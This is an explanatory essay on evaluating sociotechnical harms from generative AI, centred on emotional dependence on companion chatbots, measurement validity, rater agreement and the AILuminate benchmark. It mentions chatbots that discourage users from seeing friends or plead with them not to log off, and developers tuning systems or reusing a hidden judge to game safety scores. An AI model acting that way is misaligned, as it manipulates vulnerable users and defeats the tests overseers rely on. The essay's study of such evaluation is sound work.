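# How to improve the evaluation of sociotechnical harms from generative AI

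## What sociotechnical harms are and where their evaluation falls short

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio or video in response to a prompt. Developers, regulators and researchers evaluate these systems by systematically measuring how they behave or what effects they have. In most evaluations, someone sends the system a prompt and scores the output.

A sociotechnical harm arises from an AI system together with its users and the institutions around it, so the same model can cause harm in one setting and not in another. The term comes from a research tradition that treats a technology and the people who make it work as a single system. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition of harm as "adverse lived experiences resulting from a system's deployment and operation in the world". On that definition, evaluators who test only the model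 cannot observe harm, only factors that make it more or less likely.

Companion chatbots are applications for emotionally engaging conversation, often in the role of a friend or partner. Most users are curious or want to pass the time, but a few become dependent: they crave the conversations, submit to them in unhealthy ways, and feel persistently bad. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that some companion applications have tens of millions of users. It also cites OpenAI's finding that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, in a given week show signs of possibly heightened emotional attachment. With some 700 million weekly users, that is about a million people, though these signs do not amount to a diagnosis.

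The evidence on whether AI companions harm their users is mixed. Some studies link heavy use to loneliness and less contact with other people. Others find that chatbots reduce loneliness, or find no measurable effect on dependence. There is also evidence that people who are already vulnerable use AI more heavily, which would explain part of the link between heavy use and loneliness.

### One harm at three layers

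*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposed a framework for evaluating these harms. Its central idea, borrowed from safety engineering, is that a complex system can fail even when every component passes its own test, because of how the parts and the people interact. The framework therefore has three layers of evaluation, each of which takes in more context than the last.

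The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical parts, including its outputs, training data and filters. To test the companion chatbot at this layer, an evaluator might write a few hundred messages as if from lonely users and count how often the chatbot claims to have human feelings, discourages users from seeing friends, or pleads with them not to log off. This test is easy to repeat and would catch crude failures.

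Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, distinguish two ways in which harmful behaviour escapes a test of single replies. It can be compositional, meaning that each reply is benign but repetition causes harm. A chatbot that says "I'm glad you came back" once is harmless, but one that says it every night for six months may be less so. Harmful behaviour can also be emergent, meaning that it appears only after several turns. They cite work in which chatbots expressed selfhood, emotion or relationship much more often later in a conversation than in the opening reply. A longer scripted conversation would catch some of this, but it could not establish that anyone had become dependent, because dependence is a state of the user.

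The human interaction layer covers the people who use the system. Researchers could give the companion chatbot to one group and withhold it from another, then ask both groups some weeks later about loneliness, time with friends, and how they feel when they lose access. Weidinger and colleagues hold that evaluation at this layer always needs human participants. In 2023 they considered simulated users too immature a method for responsible decisions. Ibrahim and colleagues accept a larger role for simulation, and count an automated test as interactive if its simulated user is realistic and adapts to the conversation. But they too insist that only measurement of people can establish an impact on people. Researchers can use a simulated user to see how the chatbot behaves by the fortieth turn, but they need human participants to find out whether people come to depend on it.

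This layer also considers who the users are and how they use a product, which often differs from what its designers intended. Bengio and colleagues report that people sometimes form relationships with chatbots they started using for work. The maker of an office assistant therefore cannot assume that its users won't become emotionally dependent on it.

Evaluations at the systemic layer study society, the economy or the natural environment. Some effects are too small to detect in individual users but still matter at scale. If an AI companion slightly reduced the hours people spend with each other, a trial with 300 participants would probably not detect it, yet the loss could be large across tens of millions of users. Institutions may also change, for instance if health services start sending lonely patients to a chatbot. Almost nothing is known yet about these effects of companions. Bengio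 and colleagues describe society-wide effects of eroded autonomy as highly speculative, and add that researchers lack empirical methods to detect or measure them.

Evaluators can work on all three layers at once. The boundaries between the layers are gradual, and influence runs in both directions. For example, the opinions of the people who label training data affect the model's behaviour. A result at one layer doesn't carry over to the next, as Weidinger and colleagues illustrate with misinformation. How often a system produces false statements depends on its capability. Whether readers believe them depends on who the readers are and how the application labels its content, and whether public trust suffers depends on things like the strength of fact-checking institutions. A model that often makes errors may mislead few people if they check its output.

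### Six risk areas and five kinds of evaluation

Weidinger and colleagues also merged earlier lists of harms from generative AI into six areas.

| Risk area | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representation and toxicity | Misrepresenting groups; hateful or abusive content | An image generator that draws only Christian churches for "a house of worship" |
| Misinformation | Producing or spreading false or misleading information | A fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon that news outlets reported as real |
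| Information and safety | Leaking or inferring private or hazardous information | A system that reproduces private images from its training data |
| Malicious use | Making it cheaper or easier to do deliberate harm | Deepfake images in large numbers |
| Human autonomy and integrity | Undermining people's control over their choices; exploiting psychological weakness | A trusted chatbot that nudges its user into unsafe behaviour |
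| Socioeconomic and environmental | Widening inequality; harm to work, the economy or nature | Unfair pay for the people who label training data |

Emotional dependence belongs to the fifth area. The detailed version of the list puts it under "overreliance", next to the loss of skills from excessive use. The areas and the layers are separate classifications, so evaluators can study any of the six harms at any of the three layers.

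Evaluators have several methods. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or prompts with a scoring rule, run in the same way on different systems. In red teaming, people or other AI systems attack a system to find inputs that make it fail. In a user experiment, people use a system under controlled conditions, and researchers measure the effects on them. Monitoring tracks how people use a system after its release and what effects that use has. An audit examines the product and the organisation behind it, including its governance and documents, and can draw on results from any of the other four methods.

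Benchmarks and red teaming mostly evaluate the capability layer and are poorly suited to a companion chatbot. A benchmark covers only what its makers anticipated. Red teaming usually allows for many turns of conversation, but it assumes a user with bad intentions, unlike a lonely person who talks to a chatbot every evening. Experiments and monitoring can evaluate the human interaction layer. For systemic effects, researchers also use pilot releases, impact assessments and forecasts.

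### What the surveys found

*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to count the evaluations at each layer, though it is now a historical baseline. The team, also at Google DeepMind, searched Google Scholar, Web of Science and the websites of AI policy organisations, combining the names of risk areas and of leading models with terms such as "audit" and "social impact". They also went through developers' technical documentation, followed citations, and invited submissions through an online form. They included publications dated between January 2018 and 15 December 2023 that contained an evaluation and reported results for a generative system. They found more than 200 evaluations and labelled each by risk area, layer and modality (text, image, audio or video).

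They found three gaps, the most obvious of which was in modality. Most evaluations tested only text, four tested audio, and none tested video, although AI could already generate convincing speech and music.

The risk gap was that whole areas had very few tests, above all human autonomy and integrity, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. Coverage was narrow even in areas with many tests. Of 95 evaluations of representation and toxicity, 23% measured bias through the association of two genders with occupations. This approach came from two datasets, Winogender and WinoBias, which used gender and occupation to study how language models work out whom a pronoun refers to. Developers later reused the datasets as general tests of social bias, and the makers of image tests copied the approach. Few evaluations covered religion, age, disability or class.

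The context gap matters most for the companion. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) reports that, as of October 2023, 85.6% of evaluations addressed capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives less than 6% for human interaction and less than 10% for broader context in the December collection. The two smaller shares appear to have swapped, and neither text explains the difference. Capability accounts for more than four fifths of evaluations in both sets of figures.

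These publication counts deserve some caution because the search covered only English, the team did not check the quality of what it collected, and a set of prompts is much quicker to produce than a long study of users. One careful trial may be as informative as twenty benchmarks. Still, the survey's strongest finding is that some combinations of risk and modality had no tests, and this does not depend on the exact proportions.

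Later mappings show a similar pattern, though none repeats the count by layer. The one by Rismani and colleagues, published in 2025, covers all kinds of AI but only includes papers found in searches up to August 2023. In 257 papers, they found 791 measures of ethical qualities such as fairness and privacy. Of these, 57.3% assess the model, 42.6% its output and 25.4% the interaction between user and output (a measure can fall under more than one heading). The share for interaction is well above the earlier 9.1%, but more than half of those measures concern trust or transparency, such as whether users say they understand a decision. More troublingly, Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had empirically traced a measurement of a component to a harm that users experienced.

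Benchmarks remain mostly static. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 68% rely on single exchanges, 89% use fixed data, 81% test only known, predefined risks, and 79% reduce safety to a pass or fail rate. Nearly all of these designs would miss dependence that builds up slowly.

The number of benchmark questions assigned to a risk can also overstate how well that risk is tested. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) mapped benchmark questions to the four systemic risks in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It put 88.2% of the questions under harmful manipulation and 0.4% under loss of control. But about three fifths of the questions under harmful manipulation test for hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up, which it can do without manipulating anyone.

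*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found that developers report little about social impact, but it left effects on people and society out of its count. So nobody can tell from these mappings whether the 9.1% has grown. Ibrahim and colleagues do describe a small but growing body of studies that use real chat logs or simulated users. The *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) builds on the distinction between the layers and rates models by whether they support or harm people's physical, psychological and social flourishing. Its profiles describe models, though, so someone still has to connect them to what happens to users.

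### When evaluation matters, and who should do it

More tests would solve only part of the problem. Weidinger and colleagues name four conditions for evaluation to have an impact: tests for the relevant risks exist, evaluators run them routinely, the results have consequences, and the tests are standardised and independent. Removing any one condition while keeping the other three shows what it contributes.

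Evaluating an AI companion without testing for dependence gives users false reassurance, even if an independent laboratory examines it every quarter by a common standard and a regulator is ready to withdraw it. If the laboratory checks only for hate speech, privacy leaks and instructions for self-harm, finds little, and passes the product, users take the pass to mean that the product is safe in general.

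Routine evaluation matters because products change. Six months after an AI companion launches, the company may have added a longer memory, a voice and a new underlying model, so a trial done at launch may no longer describe the product people use. Weidinger and colleagues cite Collingridge's dilemma, which is that evaluation can shape a technology more easily early on, when evaluators have little information, than later, when they have more. They conclude that evaluation should start when a developer plans a system and continue after its release.

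If an evaluation lacks only consequences, the product ships even though everyone knows about the dependence. Weidinger and colleagues want results to reach decision-makers in time and evaluation teams to be accountable, well staffed and separate from the people who build the system. Other industries went further, and Weidinger, Raji and colleagues point to road safety in the United States, where government monitoring against mandatory standards led to the recall of millions of defective vehicles and tyres by the early 1980s.

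The fourth condition combines standardisation and independence. Without standardisation, each company picks its own questionnaire and threshold, so nobody can compare two companions. Independence matters because companies that mark their own work, even on a shared test, can tune the chatbot until it passes. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. Weidinger and colleagues therefore separate the tests that developers use to improve a system from those that assure the public, and would keep the second kind out of developers' hands.

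The conditions are also in tension with each other. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that the more often evaluators run a test, the more easily it becomes a target. Standardisation is hard to reconcile with context, since Rauh and colleagues insist that an evaluation has to fit a particular risk, modality and use. On those terms, a common test seems feasible for companion applications but not for generative AI as a whole.

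As to who should do the work, Weidinger and colleagues go by who is best placed:

- Developers of AI models have the main responsibility for capability, because they know the system and decide how to build it.
- Makers of applications are best placed to study human interaction, because they adapt the model to a purpose and hold the data on how people use it.
- Governments and other outside parties take the lead on systemic impact. They have expertise in fields such as health and finance, access to public data, and a duty to take the long view.

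These are matters of degree, since one company often fills the first two roles and outsiders have reason to test at every layer. Weidinger and Isaac place designated public authorities alongside application makers at the human interaction layer. Public authorities seem useful there because a company that sells subscriptions to the companion has the best data on users' dependence but may be the least willing to find any.

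Weidinger and colleagues concede two limits that even a complete evaluation programme would have. First, evaluation can never cover everything, because nobody tests for a failure that nobody has anticipated, and a general-purpose system has no fixed list of uses to test. Some harms are hard to measure even in hindsight because their effects are small and their causes poorly understood. For example, people suspected a link between social media and eating disorders in teenagers long before there was evidence for it. Second, measurement can itself do harm, for instance when it requires sensitive data about the people it should protect. Weidinger and colleagues therefore want evaluation to come with incident logs, a quick way for people to report harm and obtain redress, and organisations that are able to suspend a system already in use.

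The second limit is that every evaluation involves value choices about which harms to measure, whose experience counts, and what result is good enough. An hour of conversation with the companion every evening may be a bad sign in a teenager who has stopped seeing friends but a comfort to a housebound widower, and more data would not settle how much attachment is too much. Weidinger and colleagues think such thresholds are legitimate only if they come from a suitable process, such as an expert group, a democratic institution, or a deliberation centered on the people the system may affect.

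## Defining a harm before measuring it

Evaluators can't set a threshold for emotional dependence until they decide what counts as dependence, and published accounts of it differ. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the example of a user who is exclusively attached to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations. In *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) drew on research on problematic internet use to write a 20-item questionnaire for Chinese students. It covers loss of control, withdrawal symptoms, negative effects, and use of the chatbot to change one's mood. A student who chats to cheer up, without giving anything up to do so, would score some points on the questionnaire but wouldn't fit OpenAI's description.

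Social scientists call something like dependence a construct. It is abstract, so they can't measure it directly as they could a person's height. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is meant to measure.

### From a word to a number

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, argue that AI evaluators face a problem that social scientists have worked on for over fifty years, with constructs such as ideology and democracy. They borrow a framework from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier, which has four levels:

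- The background concept is everything people mean by a term, including meanings that conflict.
- The systematised concept is one explicit formulation, usually with a definition.
- The measurement instrument is the procedure that produces data, such as a questionnaire, instructions for raters, or a classifier.
- The measurements are the labels or scores for individual cases.

Wallach and colleagues illustrate this with demeaning text. Even a published definition, which refers to "dehumanizing or offensive associations", leaves a lot open. Evaluators can break it down into linguistic patterns, such as equating a social group with an animal, an object or a disease, and then train a classifier to find those patterns in each output. Wallach and colleagues think machine learning researchers tend to jump from the background concept straight to the instrument. Crowdworkers for StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs,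 two widely used tests of stereotyping, received only a high-level definition. They had to fill in the rest from their own understanding, and may have contradicted one another.

For a companion chatbot, this step would decide whether attachment alone counts as a harm, as two existing questionnaires show. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version* (2026) translates the LLM-D12, a scale of dependency on language models. Its items on relationship dependency include sharing private details with the chatbot and treating it as a genuine companion. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* uses four items on relying on AI to calm down, feeling unsettled when it is unavailable, finding it hard to stop, and struggling to manage emotions without it. In that study, attachment and enjoyment are not enough to show a problem.

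Suppose people confide in chatbot A and feel close to it, but log off easily when a friend calls. People confide less in chatbot B, but it sends a stream of notifications and many of its users can't stop using it. The scores below are invented.

| Level | Dependence as closeness | Dependence as loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by "emotional dependence", from fondness to addiction | The same |
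| Systematised concept | The user confides in the chatbot and treats it as a companion | The user needs the chatbot to manage emotions and has trouble stopping |
| Instrument | Agreement with items such as "It helps me feel less alone when I need to talk to someone" | Agreement with items such as "I find it difficult to stop or limit my conversations with AI" |
| Measurements (average out of 5) | A: 4.1, B: 2.8 | A: 1.6, B: 2.9 |

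Chatbot A looks worse on the questionnaire about closeness, and chatbot B looks worse on the one about loss of control. Neither questionnaire is wrong, and a larger sample wouldn't show which chatbot is more harmful.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) defined emotional dependence as distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. In the experiment, participants given an emotionally expressive voice version of ChatGPT used it for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 minutes for those given the text version. An evaluator who measured dependence by time spent would therefore worry more about the voice version. But voice users scored lower on the dependence scale than text users who had spent the same amount of time. Because this comparison adjusts for time, it doesn't show that voice users ended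 up less dependent overall.

The choice of definition also affects how common the problem seems. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) broke emotional overreliance down into 14 behaviours that raters can spot in a transcript. They looked for these in 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of the companion services Character.AI and Replika. At least one behaviour appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but sharing one's private life and treating the chatbot as a genuine companion made up 62% of all instances. Claims of exclusivity, statements about not needing to talk to others, and compulsive return appeared in at most 11 conversations (under 10%).

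Nguyen and colleagues say that attachment isn't inherently a problem and that no single behaviour establishes dependence. They coded harm separately and found it in 10.5% of conversations. Still, readers could easily quote the 63.2% as a rate of dependence, which would be several times too high if dependence were defined as something closer to loss of control.

### The rest of the sentence

A precise measurement requires more than a precise concept. In *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024) propose that evaluators write every measurement task in the form "measure the *amount* of a *concept* in *instances* from a *population*." Each of the four parts then needs its own definition and procedure.

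Their example is ChatSearch, an imaginary search engine. Red teaming has shown that it can produce stereotypes, and its makers want to know how often it does so in typical use. If they reuse the red team's queries, they will be sampling from the wrong population and will vastly overestimate the problem. They also have to decide whether an instance is the response alone or the response with its query, since a rater may label the two differently. To measure the amount, they first define the quantity they want, such as the share of stereotyping responses in all typical use, and then choose a statistical method to estimate it from a sample.

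The choice of instance can greatly affect the measured rate of a harm. Nguyen and colleagues found overreliance behaviours in 63.2% of the conversations they studied but in only 9.8% of user messages, and five conversations supplied about three fifths of those messages. Likewise, OpenAI found signs of heightened attachment in 0.15% of weekly users but 0.03% of messages. The two sets of figures differ in concept, instance and population, so they do not show that companion apps are hundreds of times worse than ChatGPT.

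The amount being measured can also change how systems rank. Yu and colleagues built a small demonstration benchmark on the mental health of American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. When Yu and colleagues weighted the results by severity and by how many teenagers were likely to use each system, the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times higher for the OpenAI model. A parent choosing a chatbot would want the failure rate, while a regulator deciding which system to examine first might prefer the burden, even though it is a rough estimate.

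Chouldechova and colleagues admit that their template covers what evaluators must specify but not how to carry out the measurement. It also doesn't help anyone decide which harms are worth measuring or what to do about the results.

### Evidence that a test is valid

Suppose a team has defined dependence as loss of control and written a questionnaire to measure it. The team has no true dependence scores to compare the answers with, so it needs indirect evidence that the questionnaire measures dependence. Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of such evidence.

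Face validity means that the questions look sensible. Content validity is stricter because it requires the questions to cover every part of the systematised concept. For instance, the four-item index for older adults has no question about neglected obligations, which would be a gap under OpenAI's definition but is not one under the index's own.

Scores have convergent validity if they agree with those from other validated instruments for the same construct, and discriminant validity if they don't simply track a different construct, such as loneliness. Only someone who sometimes feels alone can say that a chatbot makes them feel less alone, so a high score on the LLM-D12 item may partly reflect loneliness. The index for older adults avoids questions about isolation for this reason.

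Benchmarks have the same problem. In September 2026 the research institute Ai2 published *BenchMIRT*, a statistical method adapted from psychological testing, and used it to look for patterns in how 100 language models answered more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Ai2 found two main dimensions, safety and general reasoning. BBQ, a test of social bias that evaluators usually group with safety tests, aligned mostly with reasoning. One BBQ question involves a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, and a model can get it wrong because it mixes up the two people. A low score on BBQ is therefore weaker evidence of prejudice than it seems, though Ai2 doesn't conclude that such benchmarks are necessarily flawed.

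*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) raises the prior question of whether models' tendency to decline harmful requests is a single construct. The same doubt applies to emotional dependence, since a user may crave conversations with a chatbot without ever deferring to its judgement. If craving and deference are only loosely related, an average of the two will not describe any user well.

The remaining kinds of evidence concern what happens outside the test. Predictive validity means that scores predict later outcomes. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users reported grief and sleep problems, and a good measure of dependence taken beforehand should have identified many of them. Hypothesis validity means that scores relate to other things as theory predicts. The scale that Fang and colleagues used has some support of this kind, because participants who spent more time with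 the chatbot scored higher on it. Consequential validity concerns the effects of using the test. If a regulator penalised companies whenever users said they felt less alone, the companies might make their chatbots colder, which would leave lonely users worse off.

### What reviewers found in existing benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks*, checked how often benchmark makers do any of this. (Rismani and colleagues' similarly titled paper is a separate work.) They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, mostly from 2020 to 2024, and narrowed them to 445 that introduced a language model benchmark. A team of 29 experts then coded each one.

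Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the articles they reviewed defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks, which often target qualities like "harmlessness", were prone to contested definitions. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In 61.2% of cases the phenomenon had several parts, and Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each part separately. Where there is no agreed definition, they suggest also stating what the phenomenon does not include. For example, a test of dependence might state that daily use alone doesn't qualify.

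Most of those 445 benchmarks test abilities such as reasoning or writing code, so the figures are little evidence about safety benchmarks in particular. Yu and colleagues' review of 210 safety benchmarks provides some of the missing evidence. Only 79, or 38%, base their definitions or proxies on an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. Only 36 distinguish more serious harms from less serious ones, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the distinction. Yu and colleagues describe the typical score as a proxy of a proxy, since a set of prompts stands in for the harm and a number then stands in for the responses. They point out that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm users experience.

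Both reviews relied on people's judgement. Bean and colleagues had second reviewers recode 46 of their articles to measure agreement, which was 0.524 on a variant of kappa. Most safety benchmarks with human raters could also use this statistic.

### Agreement between raters

Two raters read the same 100 conversations with a companion chatbot and label each one harmful or harmless:

| | Rater 2: harmful | Rater 2: harmless | Total |
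|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1: harmful** | 10 | 7 | 17 |
| **Rater 1: harmless** | 8 | 75 | 83 |
| **Total** | 18 | 82 | 100 |

The two labelers agree on 85 conversations, but they would often agree even if they assigned labels at random at the same rates, because both call most conversations harmless. By chance, both would say "harmful" in about 3% of cases (0.17 × 0.18) and "harmless" in about 68% (0.83 × 0.82), for a total chance agreement of 71%.

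Cohen's kappa is the agreement that raters achieve beyond chance, as a share of the most they could achieve beyond chance:

kappa = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.48

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. The value of 0.48 reflects a weakness that isn't visible in the 85% figure, which is that the raters agreed on only 10 of the 25 conversations that at least one of them found harmful.

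Kappa depends on how common the harm is. If the same two raters had agreed on 42 harmful and 43 harmless conversations and split the other 15 as before, agreement would still be 85%, but kappa would be 0.70. Evaluators should therefore be wary of comparing kappas from samples with very different rates of harm.

Percentage agreement alone is even harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that mental health clinicians agreed 71 to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. If each clinician judged half of the responses undesirable, that would be a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. If each judged one in five undesirable, it would be only 0.09 to 0.28. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of companion chatbots, reports kappa directly. Two of its authors labelled 300 exchanges by type of user message and type of reply, with a kappa of 0.66 between them. An AI judge (a language model that does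 the labelling) had a kappa of 0.70 with one of them and 0.59 with the other.

Nguyen and colleagues had three to five raters per conversation and used Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic that can be used with varying numbers of raters. The median alpha for their overreliance behaviours was 0.73. The lowest, 0.53, was for compulsive return, arguably the behaviour closest to what most people mean by addiction. Compulsive return may be hard to see in a transcript, and it was so rare that the estimate is uncertain.

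High agreement between raters doesn't make a test valid. Two raters who both labelled a conversation harmful whenever it contained a heart emoji would have a kappa of 1.

### Is disagreement an error?

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks for *Between Rigor and Reality* and found them divided over what low agreement between raters means. One, with more than ten years' experience in evaluation, saw it as a defect. He considered reliability "necessary but not sufficient" for validity, so a benchmark whose raters disagree hasn't met the minimum requirement. Another, who works on mental health, had put his expert raters through training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling. He said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to identify harm within their own field.

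A third developer disagreed. She considered safety subjective and noted that people in different parts of the world may recognise different stereotypes. She would rather have a benchmark cover the whole range of views than push raters towards one answer. The study had five participants, mostly from the researchers' own network, so it can't show how common either view is.

The two views lead to different scores. Developers who treat disagreement as error will rewrite the instructions, retrain the raters, drop borderline items and take a majority vote, while those who treat it as information will keep every label and report how opinion divides. Suppose five people rate 100 conversations. Two of them call the same 40 conversations harmful, and the other three call none harmful. A majority vote would classify no conversations as harmful. If those two are the only raters who have ever been dependent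 on a chatbot, the vote discards the panel's most useful judgements. *PluriHarms* (2026) is an attempt to treat disagreement as information, using a benchmark that covers the full spectrum of human judgements about harm.

Keeping every label also has drawbacks. A careless rater's labels stay in the data with everyone else's, and a company deciding whether to release a product still needs a cut-off.

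Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, address this problem by asking why raters disagree. Some of the 15 split conversations in the worked case might come from mistakes, such as judging the user's message instead of the chatbot's reply, which better training would fix. Others might come from vague instructions, which someone would need to rewrite. For example, a rule to flag replies that discourage contact with friends leaves unclear whether "a quiet night in sounds nice" counts. In the rest, the raters may understand the rule but differ in their values. One rater might think a chatbot should never say "I love you" to a widower, while another sees no harm in it. Training can't resolve disagreements about values, and a majority vote only hides them.

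To tell these cases apart without interviewing every rater, Oesterling and colleagues train a simple model on each rater's past labels to find which features of a text lead that person to call it unsafe. The models predicted AI raters' labels with over 80% accuracy, and on a set of human ratings they revealed systematic differences between demographic groups. However, Oesterling and colleagues concede that clarifying a vague rule often means choosing between values, so a dispute that seems to be about wording may turn out to be a moral one.

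I expect most projects to find all three kinds of disagreement, so it is a mistake to decide in advance that disagreement is "error" or "information".

### Who takes part in the definition

If disagreement among raters comes mostly from error, a small group of well-trained experts is enough. If much of it comes from values, the choice of raters affects the result, and evaluators need enough raters from each relevant group to report each group's views separately. Choosing those groups is difficult. According to *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026), earlier studies found that moral values and individual rating habits predict safety labels better than demographics do. But collecting data on values is expensive, so evaluators often have to use age or nationality as a rough substitute.

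People can also take part earlier, before there is anything to rate. Wallach and colleagues separate conceptual debates, about whether a definition captures the right thing, from operational debates, about whether an instrument measures it well. Users and policymakers may have little to say about a classifier, but they can debate a written definition, such as whether hate speech should mean speech that promotes violence or speech that denies vulnerable groups their basic standing.

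In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared four well-known red-teaming datasets and found that each defined harm differently, from whatever human raters judged harmful to whatever breaks a model's safety rules. They also note that affected communities are often absent or included only for show, and that developers who do consult them tend to keep the decisions to themselves.

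Users can help define a harm, as Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) show in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*. They surveyed 290 American chatbot users aged 18 to 25. The 74 who described themselves as dependent on AI disagreed, on average, with the statements in existing dependence scales. These users instead described turning to a chatbot for everything, handing over their learning and decisions, and feeling their own abilities fade. Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales fail to capture dependence as young people experience it.

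The participants may instead have been describing a different harm under the same name. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship, so low scores for emotional dependence may have been correct. But this can't fully explain the results, because participants also tended to reject the plain statement "I rely too much on AI chatbots". Either way, a team that consulted only clinicians would probably have missed the loss of skills.

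Self-description is limited because people who can't stop using a chatbot may not admit it. Milton and colleagues also collected accounts from people who knew a dependent user, some of whom reported neglected relationships. A panel on emotional dependence could reasonably include relatives and former users as well as current users and clinicians. For developers who can't afford a panel, Yu and colleagues suggest stating in the benchmark's documentation whose values informed its judgements of harm.

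## Shared benchmarks

A developer that has defined emotional dependence, and documented whose values went into the definition, may still be the only one using its test. Before regulators, buyers and competitors can rely on the same benchmark, it needs:

- an agreed list of hazards, so that people know which harms a good score covers
- hidden items, because developers can tune a system to questions they have seen
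- a fixed scoring rule, so that identical replies always get the same score
- version numbers, since a score on an easy edition isn't comparable with one on a harder edition
- a rule for retirement, so that people know when to stop citing old scores
- an organisation that runs the tests, guards the hidden items and pays for upkeep.

Reusing older tests takes the least work. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) combines five existing benchmarks, including BBQ for social discrimination, HarmBench for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and XSTest for needless refusals. Researchers can run them all the same way on every model, but the questions were already public. AILuminate, a safety benchmark for general-purpose chatbots, has some version of all six features.

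### How AILuminate works

The nonprofit MLCommons, which grew out of a community that measured the speed of AI systems, runs the AILuminate benchmark. It developed the benchmark with the AI Verify Foundation, a Singaporean nonprofit, and released version 1.0 in December 2024. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's method.

The test is based on a written standard with twelve hazard categories. Five are physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas. Five are nonphysical: nonviolent crimes, hate, defamation, privacy and intellectual property. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice (on health, money, law or elections), are harmful only in some contexts. The standard sets out what a chatbot may say in each category. For example, a chatbot may give information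 about suicide but may not enable, encourage or endorse it.

Three outside suppliers wrote most of the prompts. MLCommons drew a practice set and an official set at random from the same pool, each with 12,000 prompts per language (1,000 for each hazard). In half of the prompts, the user asks outright for something harmful, and in the other half, the user tries a simple trick, such as claiming to be an AI safety researcher. The official set is secret. MLCommons calls the practice set public, although only a tenth of it is free to download and the rest is available on request.

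In the official test, the chatbot receives each prompt as a separate conversation and gives one reply. An ensemble of language models then labels the reply as violating the standard or not. Some of these models were trained on replies that three human raters had labelled by majority vote. Ghosh and colleagues use several models because a single AI judge might be biased towards systems from its own developer. They also keep the ensemble secret, because a developer could otherwise use it as a filter in a product and get a perfect score even if the product weren't perfectly safe.

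### From replies to a grade

A system's score is the percentage of its replies that violate the standard, so a lower score is better. For every grade except the highest, MLCommons divides this by the score of a reference system:

relative score = system's percentage / reference percentage

The reference is the second-best score among systems that MLCommons calls accessible, meaning that they have fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. At least two accessible systems will therefore always get a grade of Good or better.

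MLCommons' *English (US) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)*, a report on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, gives the limits for each hazard. The limits for hate imply a reference score of about 11.1%.

| Grade | Rule | Violating replies to hate prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% violating replies | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | Relative score of 0.5 or less | Up to 5.6% |
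| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 | 5.6% to 16.7% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 | 16.7% to 33.3% |
| Poor | 3 or more | 33.3% or more |

A chatbot that violates the standard in 80 of its 1,000 replies to hate prompts scores 8.0%. Its relative score is 8.0 / 11.1 = 0.72, so its grade is Good. It would need 55 or fewer violations for Very Good and at most one for Excellent.

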